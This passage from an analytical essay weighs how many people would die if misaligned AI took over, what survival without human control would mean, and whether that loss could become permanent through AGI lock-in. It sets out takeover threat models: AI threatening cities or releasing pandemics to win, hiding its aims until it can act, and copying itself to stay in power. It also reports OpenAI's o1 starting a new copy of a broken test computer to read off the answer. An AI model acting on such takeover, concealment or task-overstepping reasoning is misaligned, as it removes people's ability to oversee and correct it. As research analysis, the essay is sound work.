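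The argument also assumes that at least one AI system would want nearly all the sunlight. *On Eating the Sun* explains why it might. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, and the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with the energy the computer contains. An AI system content with one solar panel in the woods would leave plenty for everyone else, but Yudkowsky thinks its developers would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one.

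He also argues that training AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a computer, but a fault in the test had kept the computer from starting. The model found a way to start a new copy of the computer and read off the answer. This is good evidence of persistence, but we can learn little from it about whether a persistent system would care about people.

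Yudkowsky intends the argument only to refute the claim that the solar system's size would protect people from AI that is indifferent to them. He agrees that AI systems that wanted people alive could easily keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing their food would take much more. Both sides therefore agree that keeping people alive would take relatively few resources, but they disagree about whether AI systems would have any reason to use resources that way.

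### Whether a little concern would be enough

In a reply to Soares, Christiano guesses that AI systems would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of their total resources by killing people, mostly from the time saved. Building industry slowly enough to keep Earth habitable might take about a month longer, which would hardly matter to a civilisation that could expand through space for billions of years.

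Sparing humanity would take so few of an AI's resources that even a very weak preference could decide whether people live. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano notes that people spend far more than that on goals such as treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it in many ways. He could understand someone putting the chance of this as low as 50%, but not 10%.

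Yudkowsky has a partial answer. Even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random $77 items, he could buy fewer than three billion of them. There are far more possible items than that, so he would be very unlikely to buy any particular one. But people wouldn't be a random item to an AI system that had learned from their writing and dealt with them throughout its development. Another participant in the discussion suggests that AI could learn from human culture a general habit of leaving existing beings alone. Such a system might never choose to create humans but would still avoid harming those that already existed.

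Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their book's online supplement, that there are many ways to care slightly about people and few of them would turn out well for people. AI systems might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or edit them to be more pleasing. They might store everyone as software on an isolated computer, where the first person to master the system becomes a permanent dictator. AI systems that cared about all animals equally might build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

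People are still alive in several of these futures, so the examples are better evidence that survivors would live badly than that no one would survive. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI would acquire a suitable preference at all, and think that even if it did, the preference probably wouldn't last once the system began to examine its goals and modify itself. If they are right, the reason for hope is gone, but their prediction rests on theory, since no one has observed a superintelligence modifying itself.

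Soares is less certain than the book's title suggests. He tells Christiano that AI is moderately likely to care a little about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he doesn't count as survival. He also says he can't rule out with high confidence that humanity will get a small future somewhere, perhaps on an asteroid that AI has turned into a computer.

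### Payment from elsewhere

AI systems that cared nothing for people might still spare them if someone else would pay for it. For example, an AI civilisation could eventually meet aliens who valued humans and sell them the people it had kept or the brains it had recorded.

Christiano and others also discuss acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate cooperate by working out what the other would do. A human civilisation in a distant part of the universe that kept control of its AI could run simulations of AI systems that believe they have defeated their makers, and reward the ones that treat their makers kindly. An AI system that had really won might suspect that it was in such a simulation and spare people just in case.

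Soares says that one version of this reasoning has looked like "mumbojumbo" every time he has examined it. Others worry that civilisations able to make such a trade would be rare or would have better uses for their resources. An alien that valued happy minds might prefer creating a trillion new ones to rescuing eight billion humans. The amounts offered could be extremely small, so only a few buyers would be needed, but the argument depends on guesses about aliens, other universes and the decision theory that AI systems would follow. It supports survival much less strongly than the possibility that AI systems would care about people themselves.

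### When a little concern wouldn't be enough

Sparing people would take a tiny share of a civilisation's resources, but it could put a single competitor in a race far behind. Suppose two AI systems are racing to expand their industry, and each doubles its factories every month. If one waits a month to protect Earth, it ends up with half as many factories as its rival, and its share of the total falls from a half to a third. Christiano thinks conflict of this kind is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI system could gain a decisive lead quickly.

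An impatient AI system might also be unwilling to wait a month, although it would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal. Another system might care slightly about people but never get round to helping them, much as large organisations often neglect cheap, minor goals unrelated to their main work.

People could also die in the takeover itself. A fairly weak AI system might threaten cities to make governments surrender, or release a pandemic because it couldn't otherwise be sure of winning. A much stronger one might be able to take over with little violence, and might even benefit from keeping human allies for a while. Failed attempts by other AI systems could kill many people before one succeeded. Making takeover harder should make it less likely, but could also make the takeovers that still succeed more violent.

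### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that if misaligned AI takes over, about 50% of the people alive at the time will die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction is about 25%.

For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He then gives a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, for reasons such as competition or impatience. That leaves a roughly 70% chance ($0.85\times0.8$) that people are safe from expansion. He raises this a little because AI systems might care about people much more than slightly, or might not want rapid expansion at all.

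| Cause of death | Loss of life | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 25% chance that a large fraction of people die; about 30% of people die in expectation | 15% |
| AI that wants people dead or drastically altered | About 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die in expectation | 5% |
| All causes together | About 50% of people die in expectation | About 25% |

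Greenblatt's overall figure for deaths combines the 25% chance of extinction with the deaths in the other 75% of cases, where he expects about 35% of people to die. He counts people as dead if AI rewires their brains without their informed consent so that they become very different people, but not if they willingly become digital minds. He also excludes takeovers in which AI systems gain power mostly through honest trade with people.

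Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. In the discussion of Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that AI systems would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%. His figures are most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

### Three separate quantities

Estimates of AI risk often merge the chance that humans lose control, the share of people who die in the process, and the chance that the survivors last. Suppose a loss of control is 20% likely and would kill a quarter of humanity, and the survivors would then have a 60% chance of lasting. The chance of extinction is $0.2\times0.4$, or 8%, and the chance that humanity loses control but lasts is 12%.

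MIRI says its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't act aggressively soon. That figure combines all three quantities. Greenblatt's 25% is the chance of extinction if a takeover has already happened, so it leaves out the chance of losing control. Someone who accepted his figure and thought takeover was 20% likely would put the chance of extinction from takeover at 5%.

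The three quantities also depend on different things. The number of deaths during a takeover depends heavily on how much force AI systems need to win. The survivors' prospects depend more on what those systems value afterwards and whether those values last. The competition Bostrom describes could gradually eliminate AI systems that devote any resources to people.

The probability of survival also depends on the period considered. Greenblatt counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover. If survivors faced a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, they would have about a 74% chance of lasting 300 years, but only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000.

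### If people lose control gradually

People could lose influence gradually without anyone dying in the process, so their survival would depend mainly on whether they could live in the resulting economy. AI businesses could outbid them for land and energy. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, the economy could also become so specialised in serving AI that it no longer maintained the infrastructure and supply chains people need.

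Rising prices could ruin people whose incomes were still growing. Suppose a household spends 10% of its income on food and energy. If its income grows by 3% a year and the price of food and energy by 6%, these necessities will take up its entire income after about 80 years. For most of that time, the household could afford more and more of everything else.

How well wealth protected people would depend on what they owned. Someone with no assets would need help as soon as wages disappeared. Cash savings would help little against rising food prices, while shares in the businesses driving those prices up might keep pace. A farmer whose land could feed her family might be safest, since she wouldn't have to buy scarce food. But she might have to sell if she paid tax on the land's market value and AI businesses bid it up a hundredfold.

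Property rights also need someone to enforce them. AIs that own property might respect human property to avoid setting a precedent for seizing their own. However, governments have often taken one group's land while protecting everyone else's, as settlers' governments did in North America. Even a 0.5% chance each year of losing these rights would add up to about a 50% chance within 140 years.

Ownership can't protect people from heat either. If energy use on Earth grew by 5% a year, in less than 200 years it would equal all the sunlight reaching the planet. Nearly all that energy would end up as heat, and owning a farm wouldn't keep its climate fit for crops. People would need to limit what AI businesses could do on Earth or make them expand elsewhere.

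Redistribution could help people who owned nothing. Giving eight billion people $5,000 a year each would cost $40 trillion, about a third of what the world economy now produces. If the economy grew a hundredfold and necessities cost the same as today, these payments would take about a third of one percent of output. But if the prices of necessities also rose a hundredfold, providing the same standard of living would still take about a third of output.

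That difference could decide whether a country could support its people and still compete. Suppose a country's economy would grow by 5% a year if it spent nothing on supporting people, and that spending any share of its output on them cuts its growth rate by the same share. After 200 years, the economy of a country that spent a third of one percent of its output this way would be only about 3% smaller than that of a rival that spent nothing. If the country spent a third of its output, the rival's economy would be about 25 times as large. Competition alone therefore wouldn't force countries to stop supporting people while necessities stayed cheap, but a government that no longer needed its citizens might stop anyway.

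Reserving farmland, water and electricity for people would be safer than paying them a fixed amount of money, because the reserve would still meet their needs if prices rose. People would have a better chance of securing it early, while they could still influence the law. But it would last only as long as whoever held power was willing to maintain it. If people lost control gradually, their survival could also eventually depend on whether AI systems, or the few humans still in charge, cared enough to give up a small amount of resources.

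### The premises behind the disagreement

Most of the disagreement is over how likely AI systems are to have even a slight motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts the chance at 85%. Someone who replied to his notes found his reasoning sensible but put it at 10–15% at most. Using 15% instead of 85% lowers the chance that people are safe from industrial expansion from 68% to 12%, assuming the same 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. Changing the other numbers by a few percentage points would matter much less.

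The effect of competition between AI systems is harder to predict. Having many AI systems in power makes it more likely that at least one of them cares about people, but also that none can slow down without falling behind the others. A single AI system in charge could slow down and lose almost nothing, but everyone's survival would depend on what it valued.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. Someone who regards digital minds or edited humans as dead will predict far more deaths than someone who doesn't, even if both expect the same future.

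Greenblatt estimates that some humans would survive about three-quarters of AI takeovers, outcomes that an extinction-only model would leave out. He doubts that moderate disagreements about these numbers should change what people do about AI, since a takeover would be terrible either way. Soares agrees that such disagreements matter little, because he cares mostly about what happens to the rest of the universe. Another participant in the discussion of Soares's post objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed.

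## Is survival without control a catastrophe?

Suppose nobody dies when humans lose control. Everyone is healthy and rich, and people choose their own partners, friends, religion and pastimes. But AI systems settle every large question, such as what the laws are and what happens to the other planets, and no person or group can overrule or replace them. Call this the comfortable world. Whether this world is a catastrophe depends on what makes a future good. It can also depend on how the AI systems got their power and what they do beyond Earth.

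### Welfare and self-government

People in the comfortable world would be extremely well off if welfare means pleasure without pain. They would also be well off if welfare means getting what one wants, except for those who want their country to govern itself. Other theories count some things as good for people whether or not they want them. Autonomy is often one of these, so losing control would itself reduce welfare, though better health and the end of poverty might easily make up for that loss.

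In a comfortable world without human control, people lose the collective power to bring down a regime, even though each person loses very little influence. A single voter among 50 million almost never decides an election, and billions of people already live under governments they can't vote out. But rulers die and regimes fall, often because many people act together.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are attainable but not a foregone conclusion. Both individuals and groups can have control, and it can exist at one level but not another. In the comfortable world, people control their private lives, but humanity as a group controls nothing large.

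Chin and colleagues also summarise three kinds of disempowerment that Bales distinguishes. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they reduce people's power to get desirable things. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. The comfortable world involves disenfranchisement and very little incapacitation, but domination is harder to judge because the AI systems hardly ever interfere with anyone. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could. If Pettit is right, people in the comfortable world have their private freedom only because the AI systems permit it.

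But control isn't always worth having. Nyholm, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, points out that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not. In the comfortable world, humans have lost control of both AI and their own affairs. If they instead governed themselves on Earth while AI systems governed themselves elsewhere, they would have lost control only of AI.

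### Being unneeded and being powerless

The comfortable world might also seem sad because nobody has anything important to do. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would give life meaning if technology had solved every practical problem. People would lose their jobs and the usual reasons for many other activities. For example, nobody would need to exercise to stay fit if a pill worked just as well. Bostrom thinks people could still have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals, as people do when they play games.

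The philosopher John Danaher defends a similar future in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks most paid work is bad for people and would welcome its end, but he worries that automation will cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. People could try to stay useful by merging with machines, but he would prefer that they devote themselves to games and other freely chosen pursuits.

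Being unneeded is different from being powerless. A nurse in a dictatorship is needed but has no say in how her country is run. In a fully automated democracy, nobody would have to work, but voters could still replace the AI system that managed the economy. The two problems also need different remedies. Reserving some jobs for humans would make people in the comfortable world feel more useful without giving them any say, while a right to veto large decisions would give them a say without making them feel more useful.

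According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, people who are no longer needed tend to lose the power to change how they live, because institutions treat people well partly because they need them. But that is a prediction, and a society might find ways to prevent it. Bostrom and Danaher give good reasons to think that unneeded people could live well, but those reasons don't show that people should also give up that power.

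### The people alive now and the rest of the universe

Most people alive today would probably gain a great deal from the comfortable world. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years under human government, but would live another 80 healthy years under AI rule. If losing self-government removes a fraction $a$ of the value of each year, she is better off under AI rule as long as

$$80(1-a)>40,$$

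or $a<0.5$. She would have to think that self-government accounts for at least half of everything good in her life before she preferred human rule. Some people would think so, and others care more about what their grandchildren will be able to decide than about their own extra years. But for someone who is poor or seriously ill, the balance would favour AI rule even more strongly.

The comfortable world does far worse when judged by total value across the universe, even though the lives in it are just as good. If about $10^{22}$ star systems are within reach, the AI systems do nothing worthwhile outside ours, and value grows in proportion to resources, this world achieves roughly one part in $10^{22}$ of the value it could have. Making everyone ten times happier would raise this only to one part in $10^{21}$.

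This is far from ordinary judgement. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "Common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people without mentioning who governs. The comfortable world could match nearly all of that description, so anyone who admires the utopia but objects to the comfortable world probably values self-government for its own sake.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate how likely a loss is from how severe it is. If $E$ is an event and $L$ is the loss it brings, then

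$$E[L]=P(E)\,E[L\mid E].$$

Suppose two people agree that the comfortable world is 10% likely. One counts total value and expects the AI systems to waste the rest of the universe, so her expected loss is nearly 10% of everything the future could have been worth. The other counts only the welfare of people now alive and expects them to gain, so his expected loss is negative. Sienicki and Sienicki define loss so that it can't be negative, which leaves out his view, although their equation would still hold if negative losses were allowed. They accept that measuring an existential loss requires explicit choices about values.

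### What most people think

Most people may not make those choices. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise defining existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value. They say this definition relies on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share, and that this is undemocratic in a field whose researchers claim to speak for humanity. Their objection seems strong if the only complaint about the comfortable world is that distant galaxies stay empty. It is weaker if people have lost the power to govern themselves, because far more people care about that.

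In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. Respondents thought humanity should prevent extinction, but most did not consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed most people and allowed the rest to recover. More considered it uniquely bad when prompted to think about the long-term consequences, or when extinction meant losing a utopian future. Many people therefore seem to care about the quality of the long-run future once someone raises it. But the survivors in the comparison could recover, so the results don't show how people would judge a permanent loss of control.

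In *The ordinary meaning of existential risk*, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter studied how people understand and use the term and how this might inform lawmakers, according to the 2022 annual report of the Legal Priorities Project, a group that studies how law can reduce such risks. Courts often give an undefined term in a statute its ordinary meaning, so if most people take "existential" to mean extinction, a law against existential risks might not cover the comfortable world unless it did so explicitly. The report listed the paper as under review and gave no sample size or findings.

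People often leave such questions of value unspoken in public debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what. For instance, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. But across all topics, the guests left 42.5% of their value judgements implicit, a higher share than for any other kind of premise.

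The podcast's debate about AI companions is closer to the dispute over the comfortable world. One guest, Andrew Huberman, didn't contest measurements showing that the companions made people less lonely, but he questioned whether companionship from a machine was the good those measurements were supposed to capture. Two people could likewise agree on everything that happens in the comfortable world and still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe.

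### Whose potential?

Defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential leaves open whose potential that is. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* contrasts a definition based on the survival of *Homo sapiens*, which has objective criteria, with one based on Earth-originating intelligent life and its potential, which is normative throughout. The comfortable world is not a catastrophe under the first definition, but under the second the answer depends on which future counts as desirable and whether the intelligent life in question includes AI systems.

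Ord writes about humanity's potential, but in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, he explains that he doesn't mean to exclude other animals, successors to our species or creatures elsewhere. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. If AI systems came to respond to moral reasons too, they could take over the role that makes humans important to him. But if they pursued fixed goals and ignored every argument against those goals, the comfortable world would have lost its ability to recognise and correct moral mistakes.

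It is also unclear whether a future that someone else chose can fulfil humanity's potential. A field that can yield ten tonnes of wheat fulfils its potential when it does, no matter who farms it. But if a ghostwriter publishes a masterpiece under a novelist's name, the novelist hasn't fulfilled her potential to write one. On Greaves's view that potential amounts to expected value, humanity's potential is like the field's, so a very good future under AI rule could fulfil it. People who think humanity's own choices and achievements matter in themselves will see it as more like the novelist's.

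Neither comparison is obviously right. The word "potential" covers both, so anyone who uses it to argue that the comfortable world is a catastrophe needs to say which they mean. The novelist comparison also sets a demanding standard. Even under human government, most people contribute very little to their civilisation's greatest achievements, and we don't usually conclude that those achievements fail to fulfil humanity's potential.

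### Force, consent and the chance to take control back

How the AI systems got their power could change the verdict, and so could the possibility of removing them.

| Standard | AI systems took control by force | People gave informed consent | People could take control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Good for survivors, but the takeover may kill or traumatise people | Good | Good, with some protection if conditions worsen |
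| Self-government | Lost without anyone's agreement | Given up by those who agreed, lost by everyone else | Largely kept, because people have only delegated decisions |
| Interests of people now alive | Depends on the harm during the takeover | Good for most | Good, and more secure |
| Total value | Depends on the AI systems' goals, and force is a bad sign | Depends on the AI systems' goals | Higher if people can recognise and correct mistakes |

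If AI systems take control by force, the comfortable world is worse mainly because of what happens during the takeover. Seizing power over people's objections is also evidence that the systems might later take away people's comforts in the same way. But if they do keep everyone comfortable, daily life afterwards is no worse than if people had agreed to hand over control.

Consent should probably matter more. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions that a handover of control to AI could be voluntary or involuntary. For a handover to be voluntary and informed, people would have to understand what they were giving up, know that it was permanent and be able to refuse without ruin. A country that agreed only because its rivals would otherwise destroy it would be acting under duress. People might also rely on advice from AI systems that could have an interest in the decision.

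Even an honest vote would bind the people who lost it. If 99% of eight billion people agreed, 80 million people, nearly the population of Germany, would still lose their self-government against their will. Later generations would have no vote. Nobody alive voted to ratify the American constitution either, but Americans can amend it, while people in the comfortable world couldn't change how they are governed. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that justified letting them choose. His argument fits less well here, since people in the comfortable world keep their private freedom, but it is a good reason to doubt that consent can justify an irreversible handover.

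Whether survival without control is a catastrophe depends most on whether people could take control back. If they could, they would be delegating decisions, as shareholders do when they elect a board of directors, and would still be governing themselves in an important sense even if they never used their power over the AI systems. The power has to be real, though, unlike in Greaves's case of a secret lock-in, where people only believe that they can overthrow their rulers.

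It could also make the future more valuable. Suppose AI systems have an even chance of using the universe perfectly, which is worth 1, or wasting it completely, which is worth 0. A permanent handover is then worth 0.5. Suppose people can take control back and achieve 0.8 on their own, and that they do so half the time when the AI systems are wasting the universe and 10% of the time when they aren't. The expected value is

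$$0.5\,(0.9\times1+0.1\times0.8)+0.5\,(0.5\times0.8)=0.69.$$

But people might judge and govern badly. If they achieved only 0.3 on their own, and removed good AI systems half the time and bad ones only 10% of the time, the value would fall to 0.34, which is less than for the permanent handover. Someone who cares only about total value should want people to keep this power only if they are likely to use it reasonably well, while someone who values self-government would want them to keep it anyway, as we usually let adults make their own mistakes.

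### The value of AI successors

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI systems themselves have no interests. If they are conscious, they could have lives as good as ours or much better, and there could be far more of them. Greaves identifies two things that make humans special from an impartial point of view: an unusually high capacity for wellbeing, and the intelligence to support large populations and perhaps settle other planets. AI systems might surpass humans in both. Greaves also notes that even non-sentient AI could create large numbers of other beings who live well.

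Ord and Cotton-Barratt proposed the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. A handover to wise and happy successors could be one if human governments would otherwise have squandered the future.

Conscious AI systems would also make it harder to justify human control. Suppose eight trillion of them live alongside eight billion people. If every conscious being had one vote, humans would have about 0.1% of the votes and would lose control of major decisions through ordinary elections. Permanent human rule would then look more like the control over others that Nyholm criticises. But equal votes would also cause problems, because an AI system that could copy itself could multiply its votes.

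The AI systems might instead have no experiences at all, even if they built cities and wrote moving poems about their happiness. A universe full of them would then be worth nothing to someone who thinks that only conscious lives matter. Their reports wouldn't settle the question, because a system trained on human writing could describe feelings convincingly whether or not it had any. Some conscious systems might also suffer. If there is a 50% chance that successors' lives would be worth 1 in total, a 40% chance that they would be worth nothing and a 10% chance that they would be worth −1, their expected value is 0.4, which is better than a human future worth 0.3 but worse than one worth 0.5.

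Many people would reject the comparison altogether. Parents don't usually think replacing their children with happier ones would be an improvement, and people can feel the same special concern for humanity. Good lives for AI systems could make the comfortable world valuable overall without restoring anything people had lost.

### When survival is worse than extinction

The comfortable world is better than extinction for the people in it, but some futures with survivors are worse than no future. Researchers call these dangers suffering risks, or s-risks. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* gives two definitions. The older one covers suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. The newer one covers suffering that is significant compared with the amount we should expect in the future.

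The older definition can include futures that are good overall. Suppose $10^{20}$ people live in the future, and one life in a million is full of suffering while the rest are good. That makes $10^{14}$ terrible lives, roughly a thousand times the number of humans who have ever lived. A suffering catastrophe is therefore worse than extinction only when the suffering outweighs everything good, and people disagree about how much suffering that takes.

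Survivors could suffer, for example if AI systems or a human dictator kept them alive to punish them. But survival could be worse than extinction even if all eight billion people on Earth were comfortable, because AI systems might be running trillions of conscious programs elsewhere as workers, with no concern for whether they suffered. People on Earth might never find out, and if they did, they would have no power to stop it.

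Even people who don't consider extinction very bad have reason to fear such outcomes. Greaves observes that they would probably still count a totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe, because they might doubt that it matters whether future people exist but still think it matters how those people live.

A small chance of great suffering can also reverse the judgement on a measure that saves everyone's life. Suppose a safety technique removes a 10% chance of extinction and replaces it with a 9% chance of the comfortable world and a 1% chance of a future full of suffering. If extinction is worth 0, the comfortable world $h$ and the suffering future $-s$, the technique is an improvement only if

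$$9h>s.$$

Someone who counts only people alive today would probably approve of the technique, because most of them would live well instead of dying, unless the suffering future were more than nine times as bad for them as the comfortable world is good. But someone who counts total value could find the technique far worse than doing nothing if they expect the AI systems to leave the rest of the universe empty in the comfortable world and fill it with suffering in the other case. Across $10^{22}$ star systems, $s$ could be vastly larger than $9h$.

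## Would a loss of control be permanent?

A temporary loss of control could be terrible for the people who lived through it, but a permanent one would also affect everyone who came after them. Arguments that AI systems will take over, or that people will gradually hand them power, don't show whether the loss would be permanent.

It also isn't obvious what counts as permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reserves "strict loss of control" for the worst kind of harm, from which no later action could allow society to recover, with extinction as its main example. It also discusses a definition on which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". That is a much weaker condition than having no path at all. In 1980 few people in Eastern Europe could see a clear path out of communist rule, but it ended about ten years later.

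### A threshold with a harder way back

Some writers describe a loss of control as a phase transition. On this view, human influence would hold up fairly well until conditions crossed a threshold, then fall quickly, and restoring the old conditions wouldn't bring it back. Some shallow lakes behave this way. Fertiliser can wash into a clear lake for years with little visible effect, until algae take over and the water turns murky. Clearing the water then requires cutting the fertiliser well below the level at which it turned murky.

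A standard equation for this behaviour is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=r+x-x^3.$$

Let $x$ be humanity's influence over civilisation, positive when people steer and negative when they don't. Let $r$ be how strongly conditions favour human direction, for example because institutions need people's work. The middle term represents feedback, since influence helps people gain more influence, and the last term keeps $x$ from growing without limit. The equation only illustrates a threshold; it isn't fitted to any society, and its units are arbitrary.

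| Conditions, $r$ | Influence in the high state | Influence in the low state | Time to get over a small shock in the high state |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.19 | No low state | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.5 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | −1.13 | 1.2 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | −1.15 | 5.3 |
| −0.5 | No high state | −1.19 | – |

Suppose a society starts in the high state at $r=0$ and conditions slowly worsen. By the time $r$ reaches −0.3, influence has fallen by only about a fifth. But when $r$ falls below about −0.385, the high state vanishes and influence drops to about −1.2. Bringing $r$ back to zero then leaves the society in the low state. It returns to the high state only when $r$ exceeds about +0.385, so people would have to make conditions much better than they were at the start.

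Without a threshold, acting late would be far less dangerous. If the equation were $dx/dt=r-x$, influence would fall as conditions worsened and recover as they improved, and people who acted late would lose only the time before it recovered. If they are strong enough, feedback loops like those in *Gradual Disempowerment*, or the thresholds Kasirzadeh describes, could make the first equation the better model.

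Even a threshold doesn't make the loss permanent in this model, because a large enough rise in $r$ always restores human influence. The loss is permanent only if something keeps $r$ down, and whoever is in charge after the transition might be able to do that.

The literature mostly uses the language of phase transitions as a comparison. Christiano wrote of a "rapid phase transition" when automated systems fail together, but he didn't specify a threshold or a path back. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) cites analyses of population, economic and technological growth which suggest that the world is approaching a "critical transition or regime change" in 2050, give or take twenty years. These analyses support the claim that growth can't keep accelerating, but they don't show whether humans would still be in charge afterwards, or how hard it would be to regain control if they weren't.

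### Could anyone see it coming?

Ecologists look for warning signs that a lake or fishery is close to a threshold. As a system approaches one, it recovers more slowly from small shocks, so its fluctuations tend to become larger and last longer. The last column of the table shows the same slowdown, with recovery taking about ten times as long at $r=-0.38$ as at $r=0$, even though people still have most of their influence at that point.

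Something similar could work for human control. Researchers could record how long a hospital takes to resume work when its AI system fails, or how long a legislature takes to reverse an automated decision that voters dislike. If those times grew from days to months, that would be a reason to worry even if services were excellent. Researchers would have to measure people's influence specifically, because AI could make hospitals recover from failures faster while leaving staff less able to overrule it.

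Such signs are probably less reliable here than in ecology. Ecologists can compare many lakes, but there is only one global civilisation. The signs also work best when conditions change slowly relative to a system's recovery time, and AI may change conditions too fast for that. A sudden takeover might produce no warning. At $r=0$, a shock that pushed influence from 1 to just below zero would send society into the low state, even if every earlier measurement had looked healthy. And if AI systems were concealing their aims until they could win, the record might look best just before they acted. Lengthening recovery times would therefore be a useful warning of gradual disempowerment, but short ones wouldn't rule out a sudden takeover.

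### Recovery or extinction

A different simple model asks what happens to survivors after they lose control. Society can be in one of three states: human direction, survival without control, or extinction. Suppose that a society without control recovers at a rate $\rho$ per year and dies out at a rate $\varepsilon$ per year. In any short period, the chances of the two events are in the ratio $\rho$ to $\varepsilon$, so the chance that recovery comes first is

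$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+\varepsilon}.$$

Society has a 91% chance of regaining control if recovery is ten times as likely as extinction in any given year, and a 9% chance if recovery is a tenth as likely. These figures are also illustrations, since nobody knows either rate.

The ratio also doesn't show how long people would have to wait. If $\rho$ is 1% a year and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, the wait for either event averages about 91 years. If both rates are a thousand times lower, the chance of recovery is still 91%, but the average wait is 91,000 years, and more than 3,000 generations would live without control. Few people would call that temporary, although it would still be a small part of a future that lasted a billion years.

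Recovery might not last either. If people lost control again each time they regained it, and the odds never changed, they would recover an average of ten times before dying out in the first case and 0.1 times in the second.

If there were no risk of extinction, any constant chance of recovery, however small, would eventually make recovery certain. A loss of control that humans survive can therefore be permanent only if the chance of recovery falls towards zero. That chance may be low from the start. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery, so whatever caused the loss may already have damaged the means of reversing it. But they don't think recovery has to reproduce today's institutions, which makes it easier to achieve.

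### How the way back could close

MacAskill discusses what could make a social order last almost indefinitely in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The mechanism most relevant to a loss of control comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.)

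AI systems that had taken power for themselves could protect their goals in the same way that a dominant power could use AGI to make a constitution permanent. The dominant power would train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It would then put the AGI in charge of the police and the army, or build every military robot to obey the constitution and stop anyone from making robots that don't. It would store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack could destroy them all, and reload the original from time to time to check whether later versions had drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what the American constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

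Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of society as locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has shrunk a great deal. A locked-in society can therefore still change. For example, AI systems could keep replacing one another's governments forever, and humanity's loss of control would still be locked in if power was very unlikely to return to people.

MacAskill also argues that advanced technology could remove most of the things that have brought down regimes in the past. One is the death of the ruler, which a digital ruler could avoid. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Another is that children often reject their parents' values, but a regime that could design its citizens could make them loyal from the start and would then hardly need to watch them.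 People also change their minds, though they might use new technology to make their own beliefs unshakeable. New inventions upset old hierarchies, but this would stop once society had discovered everything useful. A world government would also have no foreign rivals.

Space could preserve a division of power even without a single ruler. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are light years apart and defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever an attacker hoped to gain. Whoever settled a system first might therefore keep it indefinitely. Settlement could begin soon after AI transformed industry, since MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small, fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it. This defensive advantage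 would also protect humans who kept some star systems of their own, but it would do little for people on an Earth that AI systems already controlled.

A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the beginning. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". How well this works depends on how quickly the regime becomes safer. If the periods keep doubling in length and the regime has a 10% chance of falling in each one, it has about a 48% chance of lasting 1,270 years and a 12% chance of lasting ten million, but it eventually falls. If its chance of falling also halves from one period to the next, it has about an 81% chance of never falling.

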